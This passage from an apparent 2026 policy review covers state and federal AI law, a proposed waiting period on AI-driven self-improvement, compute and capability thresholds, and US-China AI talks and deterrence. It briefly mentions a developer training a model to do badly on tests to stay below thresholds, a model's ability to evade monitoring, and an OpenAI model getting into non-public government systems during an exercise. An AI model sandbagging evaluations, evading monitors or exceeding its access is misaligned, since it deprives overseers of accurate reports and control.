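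A common rule can even remove a disadvantage of being careful, because a developer that spends money on testing no longer competes with domestic rivals that don't. The worry about foreign rivals is harder to dismiss, and it would be a strong objection to a law that slowed developers down, but these laws mainly require developers to write things down and tell the truth.

### The fight over state laws

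President Trump began the federal campaign against state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to block state AI laws since the order.

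In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and create no new federal regulator. States could still enforce general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection. The proposal would therefore threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Bonta could probably argue that his suit against OpenAI falls under the exception for general laws.

Members of Congress have offered to replace the state laws with something of their own:

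- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and set federal rules for frontier models. The legal think tank LawAI calls it the best federal attempt so far, but opposes it in its current form and wants narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.
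- In July, after the Hugging Face hack, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

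Congress had passed none of these by the end of November, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January. A federal law that allowed the government to block a model could reduce existential risk enough to be well worth the loss of both state laws, since neither grants that power. Preempting them without a federal replacement would remove the only American statutes written for frontier models and leave prosecutors with laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

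The EU has also delayed part of its AI Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties depend on what a system is for. A week after the amendment took effect, the AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

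## A proposed legal speed limit on AI that builds AI

None of the laws in force in California, New York or the European Union limits how fast a developer may improve its models. On 30 November 2026, eleven weeks after his first essay on pacing, Dario Amodei asked for a law that would. Amodei outlines five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
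2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer has to wait before it uses a much stronger model to improve later ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and blocks models that cross them without matching improvements in safety and security.

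The risk assessments would cover models that a developer never sells, which the state laws barely address. But the power to block training is the biggest change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the second and fifth elements together as close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined procedure for decisions to block training, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but expects disputes over every decision, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

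### The waiting period

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have used AI for years to filter training data and make their chips' calculations more efficient. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

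His speed limit would draw a line between these extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody may use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has experimentally adopted a 14-day version itself. According to Parekh, it can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. It has also postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) for its next models from November to January at the earliest. These steps came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

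The waiting period would start only when training ends, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's accidents of 2026, which happened during testing and training. But it would give outsiders some weeks to find faults in a finished model before that model helps shape the next one.

### How much time it buys

A simple timeline shows why a 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days per model. It rests on these assumptions:

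- Each generation of models requires 360 days of research at the pace humans would manage without AI.
- The model in use at the start doubles that pace, and each new generation doubles it again.
- Work on a generation starts on the day the previous one finishes training.
- During a wait, the developer carries on with the newest model it is allowed to use.
- Nothing else slows the work, such as a shortage of chips.

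The starting pace roughly matches METR's estimate for Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives that estimate as about twice the historical rate of progress, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The later doublings are invented. The table gives the day each generation finishes training.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
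|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 270 | 277 | 300 | 315 |
| 3 | 315 | 329 | 375 | 405 |
| 4 | 338 | 359 | 420 | 450 |
| 5 | 349 | 377 | 450 | 495 |
| Delay to generation 5 | none | 28 days | 101 days | 146 days |

Under the 60-day wait, the developer has to use its old model from day 180 to day 240. That model works at twice the human pace, so it completes 120 of the 360 days of research needed for generation 2. Generation 1 then does the other 240 at four times the human pace, which takes 60 days. Generation 2 is ready on day 300 instead of day 270, so the 60-day wait delays it by 30 days.

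As long as the next generation takes longer than the wait, a wait of w days delays a developer by w × (1 − 1/g) days, where g is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model makes research ten times faster, a 60-day wait causes a delay of 54 days. If it makes research only 10% faster, the delay is about five days. The wait therefore slows a developer most when a model is a big leap, which is when caution matters most.

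The wait also prevents the worst kind of runaway. Without it, the gaps between generations in this example halve each time, so unchecked feedback would, in the arithmetic, produce infinitely many generations before day 360, which is impossible in practice. With a 60-day wait, no model younger than 60 days can speed up research, so the feedback always lags. Progress still accelerates, and generation 9 arrives on day 510.

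More detailed modelling gives similar figures. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) also finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm each other.

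In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In the example above, delaying generation 5 by a year would require a wait of about a year, far longer than Anthropic's 14 days. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even if all progress stopped during each wait, six generations of waits would add up to only 84 days of delay. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

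Postponing the training run probably gains even less time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and in Lifland's model the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

### What should start the clock?

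Developers often keep adjusting a model after they first use it, so a law that imposes a waiting period after training has to specify when training ends. California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill's waiting period starts at the last change to a model's weights. During that period, a large developer may train, test and sell the model and use it for safety work, but may not use it to automate frontier research. The bill does not yet specify how long the period lasts.

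That is a clear starting point, and a developer could keep working under it by freezing one copy of a model for the waiting period while improving another. Deciding which models count as "significantly" more capable is harder. If the law compares each model only with the one before it, a developer can take many small steps and never trigger the waiting period. Comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its waiting period would close that loophole, but officials would still need some measure of capability.

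They would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. A developer could relabel an experiment as safety work or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a definition that covers some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI.

### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

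Existing laws mostly count the computation used to train a model instead of measuring its capability. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

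Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and 4.6 × 10^23 in three. A fixed statutory threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore permit far more powerful models over time. In two years, a developer staying just below it could build a model that would take about 3.6 × 10^27 operations today.

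Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but a lower threshold would cover more small companies and universities, and the size of each cut would depend on an uncertain estimate. SB 27 uses a threshold of 10^25, which, at a sixfold gain a year, can achieve what 10^26 could about 15 months earlier. Lifland and colleagues worry that developers will do their research with new models just under the threshold, which may already outperform the older, larger models they could use only after a wait of several months.

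Kaplan nevertheless considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible if developers need a lot of computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A limit on a developer's total research compute might then work where a limit on one training run fails. SB 27 also contains such a limit, and Lifland prefers one to Amodei's capability thresholds. Amodei suggested both approaches in September but now favours thresholds, because they reward a developer for making its models safer. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs are fairly easy to game, and would combine them with safety tests and speed limits.

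### Measuring capability instead

Ho and colleagues show how a regulator could compare models that have taken different tests. They fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. A law could start the clock for any model 0.2 units above the best one already cleared, which at that pace would happen every four to five months.

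A developer could stay under such a line by training a model to do badly on the relevant tests, or by building one that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation of this kind. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any such scale because nobody has shown that one extra unit means the same improvement everywhere, as one degree does on a thermometer. If Lewis is right, deciding what counts as "significantly greater" will always require some judgment.

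OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and does not depend on tests. Developers would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and named three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test. A limit would also encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's examples include OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss but scored 137 on a capability index, compared with 149 for o3.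 Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan would use several measures together, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup is closest to what the law is meant to control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But these figures come from inside the company, which has an interest in reporting low numbers once they can trigger a halt. Embedded evaluators would need to check the figures, and METR's first assessment suggests that even they may have to interpret ambiguous evidence.

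### When penalties help, and when they overshoot

A strict rule can also stop work that was worth doing. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model to work out when to punish unsafe firms. In the model, firms race in pairs towards a prize and copy whichever strategy earns most. A careful firm pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. A careless firm avoids that cost and moves s times as fast, but runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

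If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the cost of precautions. Suppose that careless firms are 1.5 times as fast, and that two careful firms earn 50 each per unit of time. The other payoffs then depend on the risk:

| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Careless firm against a careful one | Careful firm against a careless one | Both careless | What spreads | What pays firms best overall |
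|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 | 37.5 | Carelessness | Care |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Care | Care |

Punishing careless firms is useful only in the middle region, where r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or 33% to 78% in this example. Firms learn to be careful on their own when r is above this range. When r is below it, penalties slow down firms that were right to hurry, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In a 2021 paper, they find that rewarding careful firms avoids this problem.

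Their 2022 paper, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation*, suggests an alternative. Firms choose whether to sign a binding promise to be careful, and only those that sign and then break it face sanctions. If signatories are careful only towards each other, a firm at 50% risk gets 50 by signing and 37.5 by refusing, so it signs. At 20% risk, it does better by refusing, and it faces no sanction for doing so. The White House accord includes a voluntary promise but no sanction for breaking it.

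These figures count only a firm's own losses. Once the harm to everyone else counts too, penalties are justified at much lower risks.

The penalty needed to enforce a speed limit also depends on whether inspectors can block training. Suppose that in the two-developer example at L = 100, inspectors catch a lone racer half the time and make it go slowly. The racer gets 47 when caught and 53 when not, so it loses nothing by racing. A fine is still necessary, but it only has to exceed 6. Without the power to block training, it would have to exceed 12.

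SB 27 would fine a developer up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each day of a violation. The percentage is still blank. At 1%, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million a day. Fines would take 120 days to reach $60 billion, which is a penalty of 6 if the prize of 100 stands for $1 trillion. That is a serious deterrent if someone notices the breach, but the bill requires no independent check of developers' compute figures until October 2028.

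### Would it entrench the leaders?

David Sacks, who had called Amodei's September essay a bid for regulatory capture, said the same of the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Thompson (2026) argues more mildly in *Frontier Overhangs* that calls for pacing in general may be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading developers.

Parts of the plan count against this suspicion. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. The wait also burdens the leader most, because its followers don't yet have the model whose use is delayed.

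The capability thresholds are more open to regulatory capture. Whoever designs the tests decides which models may go ahead, and the leading developers employ many of the people who know how to design them. An agency that borrowed Anthropic's tests could end up requiring whatever Anthropic already does. This risk is a reason to pay for independent expertise, and it makes Sacks's objection stronger against the fifth element than against the fourth.

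### Would it help foreign rivals?

Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait delays American developers by about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, assuming Chinese developers do not slow down too. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can hold China back in other ways, chiefly by tightening controls on chip exports.

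This reply works for a short wait, but not for the years that Lifland thinks researchers need to make superintelligence safe. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. A domestic speed limit is therefore useful mainly for gaining some months and practising slowing down.

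### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative but doubt that its capabilities will set the pace of its effects. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

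Unlike a speed limit, resilience protects against models from every developer, including foreign developers and those that cheat. Hospitals with well-protected computers are safer no matter whose model attacks them. Resilience also doesn't require agreement on how to measure capability. But it helps much less against loss of control, the danger a speed limit addresses, and it takes time to build. Leicht argues that slower progress would let defenders keep up, and might spare the industry more drastic intervention later. The main tension between the two approaches is that they compete for political attention.

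### The Congress of 2027

The bills before the current Congress lapse when it ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both houses. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Leicht expects politicians to attempt some form of pacing soon, and fears that if they lack a workable design, they will ban new models or shut down one or two developers.

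A federal speed limit in 2027 still looks unlikely. President Trump, who has rejected calls for regulation, would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. His administration also wants to override the state laws that Amodei would keep. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh notes that it names no role for government and no means of enforcement.

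Risk assessments, audits and evaluators have better prospects, because six companies have already accepted similar measures in the White House accord. California may impose the waiting period sooner, since its SB 27 would take effect on 1 April 2027 if legislators pass it in time. Even that could be late, because Lifland and colleagues all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a leading developer's human researchers sometime in 2027.

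## Talks and threats between the United States and China

An American limit on the speed of AI development can last only about as long as the American lead over China. A longer slowdown would require an arrangement between the two governments. In 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build. Some strategists expect threats to achieve more than talks.

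### Why states are harder to bind than companies

A company can sue a rival that breaks a contract, but no court could make China pay damages for breaking a promise to the United States. The two governments are also unlikely to find an escrow agent they would both trust with a large deposit. States have to enforce agreements themselves, with tariffs, export bans and, in extreme cases, force.

States also have more to lose than companies by coming second. A company loses a market, but a state may fear that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. In the two-developer example at L = 300, two companies would be in an assurance game. But if coming second lowers the payoff by another 100, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so two states with that fear would each do better by racing, whatever the other did.

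Each side can also doubt the other's motives. If the leader proposes a slowdown, the follower may suspect it of trying to preserve its lead, and if the follower proposes one, the leader may think it wants time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

Governments, unlike companies, can restrain every AI developer in their territory without worrying about antitrust law, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development.

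### From Geneva to Washington

| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | One day of talks, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Both affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, New York | First AI dialogue under Trump, as part of trade talks |
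| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions |

In Geneva, China complained about American technology restrictions, which have been an obstacle ever since. Unofficial talks made more substantive progress. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but they could not commit their governments to this limit.

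The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons was easier to reach because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Neither gains much by breaking such a promise, so it needs little enforcement. A race could change those incentives. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

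The talks resumed in September 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led them, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. A few days later, Trump received Xi at the White House, and each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed.

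ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI.

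Neither government explained which incidents would require a warning or what the warning should contain. The White House gave more detail about coal, announcing that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of it from the United States in 2027 and 2028, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit did not resolve the competition over technology or the issue of Taiwan.

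### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

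It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for one, and a week later the caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as planned for that month. But Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen, so the governments may count the talks around the leaders' summit there as the exchange.

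Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China interprets the agreement the same way, the agreement extends the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. However, an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds would still count as involved, and neither side can easily check what happens in the other's command posts.

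Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risked little by calling for coordination, since he could expect Trump to refuse. His response to an American offer to slow down would have been better evidence of whether he meant it.

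Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a modest step towards common standards, and both governments could take it without revealing how their best models work.

### What an incident channel can do

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. A US-China channel for AI incidents would serve a similar purpose, because an accident with an AI agent can look like an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally, but a Chinese ministry that found an American model in its computers might have taken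 it for an attack.

Suppose that Chinese officials find American AI agents in a power grid and initially think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They believe that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents, and would send a false one to cover up 20% of attacks. Receiving a warning would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 9%, while receiving none would raise it to about 77%. So once a channel exists, a failure to use it is alarming, and a government that learns of an accident late could make a crisis worse by staying silent. That could easily happen, because developers may also find out late, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face hack.

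In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent also wants to use the talks to agree on the main dangers, including runaway agents and hackers who don't work for any state (the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, 2026). Both governments benefit from warnings about these dangers, so they have reason to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

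A channel does not make racing less attractive, though. At L = 100, a state with a slow rival still gains 6 by racing, however promptly the two report their accidents. Over time, frank reports might convince both states that the danger is greater than they thought, which would raise L. But a rival can also learn from a frank report what a model can do, so governments will be tempted to leave out the most informative parts. When CNBC asked Bessent about the Hugging Face hack, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible and that developers could slow down whenever they liked.

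### The compute gap

The United States has an advantage over China in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

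This compares only two sites, so the gap between the countries could be larger or smaller. Taken at face value, the gap is a factor of about 14. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 18 months of progress to close the gap. Yet Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

One explanation is that catching up is easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a follower can train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, a method called distillation, or steal the competitor's weights. The paper places AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a major state. If theft and distillation account for much of China's progress, better security might protect the American lead more than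 another restriction on chips would.

The American government wants to keep its lead in AI and talk with China about accidents. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. China wants cooperation on safety and access to technology. It can offer to restrain its own developers, which the United States has no other peaceful way to achieve. It also controls exports of rare earths that American industry needs.

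### Do export controls create leverage?

As of November 2026, the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell to China under licence was the second-tier H200. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Supporters argue that controls give the United States time for precautions and something to offer in a negotiation. Controls can also make cheating less rewarding. For example, if controls reduce China's chance of winning as a lone racer from 80% to 65% at L = 100, its payoff from racing falls from 53 to about 40. That is less than the 47 it would get if both countries went slowly and had equal chances of winning.

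But this works only if China gets equal chances when it cooperates. If the controls stay in place regardless and cut its share under mutual restraint from 50% to 35%, China gets about 32 by going slowly and 40 by racing. It then gains 8 by racing, compared with 6 without any controls. So controls give the United States leverage if it is prepared to relax them in return for restraint and restore them after a breach, but if China expects them to be permanent, they give it another reason to race.

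Critics think the controls have already damaged the trust that talks require. A week before the Shenzhen summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Such criticism is expected from a state newspaper, but it is consistent with what Chinese officials said in Geneva two years earlier. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who expects the two sides to build trust on easier subjects first, such as farm exports.

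Controls also lose value as China learns to do without American chips. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he said China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has years in which to trade the controls for something. It has shown little sign of wanting to do so, and it has not asked for a slowdown.

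### Bargaining by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that rival powers can restrain each other without trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

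The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. The three think the AI powers are already in this situation. The threat can deter a rival only if a state can detect the rival's bid, both sides know who is doing what, the threat is credible, and the rival knows where the red line is.

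**Detection.** Large data centres are hard to hide, and developers' security is weak enough for spies to get in. Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that a breakthrough in algorithms might not show up in chips or buildings, and that a false alarm could provoke a needless attack. Kaplan's disclosure that outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute supports Arnold. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state can learn about a project through espionage. That is plausible for today's American companies, but less so for a secret government project. Because this kind of deterrence relies on espionage, it also becomes less reliable when a developer protects its weights from theft.

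Covert sabotage can fail to change a state's behaviour because the state may not know it has been punished. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but it only delayed Iran's programme, and the operators at first seem to have taken the damage for ordinary faults. Sabotage of an AI training run could be mistaken in the same way, since training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A state that does recognise the sabotage may retaliate.

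A threat of sabotage can deter racing even if the attack would probably fail. Suppose that at L = 100 a successful attack cuts a lone racer's chance of the prize to 20% and restores the 2% risk of catastrophe. The racer then gets about 18 instead of 53, so a 17% chance of success is enough to make racing worse than restraint. If the attack only forces the racer back to an even contest at the slow pace, the racer gets 47, which is no worse than restraint, so the threat does not deter racing.

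But the attacker has to be willing to carry out the threat. In the same example, a slow state whose rival races gets 2 if it does nothing. An attack with a 50% chance of success raises that by about 37, before any retaliation. If the attack brings a 10% chance of a war in which the attacker would lose 400, the expected loss is 40, which is more than the gain, so the threat is a bluff. At L = 300 the gain is about 50, so the threat is real. MAIM therefore works best between states that are already very afraid of AI, and those states might agree to slow down without it.

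In 2025, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to strike a rival that has not attacked anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a state can start with limited, covert steps well short of war. These are easier to threaten credibly, but are also the most likely to cause only a short delay.

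The obvious candidate for a red line is recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, doubt that gradual progress offers a clear enough point at which to act. In 2026, no government publicly treated the acceleration of research at Anthropic as a reason for sabotage, which supports their doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be exact to deter, and that governments can clarify it through talks. But neither the United States nor China has announced one, so a developer could cross the other country's line without knowing it exists.

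Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a forecast than as a policy. A state that believes it is about to lose control of its future may well attack data centres, even if no one has designed a system of deterrence around that possibility. The risk of such an attack makes a bid for dominance more dangerous for the country that attempts it.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

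*Against racing to AGI* argues that the same danger is a reason not to race. States race for security, but a state that seems about to win gives its rivals their strongest reason to sabotage it or start a preventive war. AI may also weaken nuclear deterrence during the race, for instance by helping to locate submarines. If a state even suspected that a rival could find its submarines, it would put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

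Racing also undermines the research meant to make it safe. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use to a state that will not stop when a model fails them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Even if researchers solve alignment, the winner of the race still has to deal with misuse and with rivals who fear domination.

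Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival does. To account for the extra dangers, they lower the payoff if both race from 2 to 1. Each country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because 1 is better than 0 and 4 is better than 3. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that a lone racer gains less than it expects.

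They question whether being first brings dominance. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's models, but not one whose models are only slightly behind. The winner may need a lead of many generations of models, and theft, distillation and sabotage make such a lead hard to keep. An intelligence explosion could still produce one quickly, but they admit nobody knows how likely that is.

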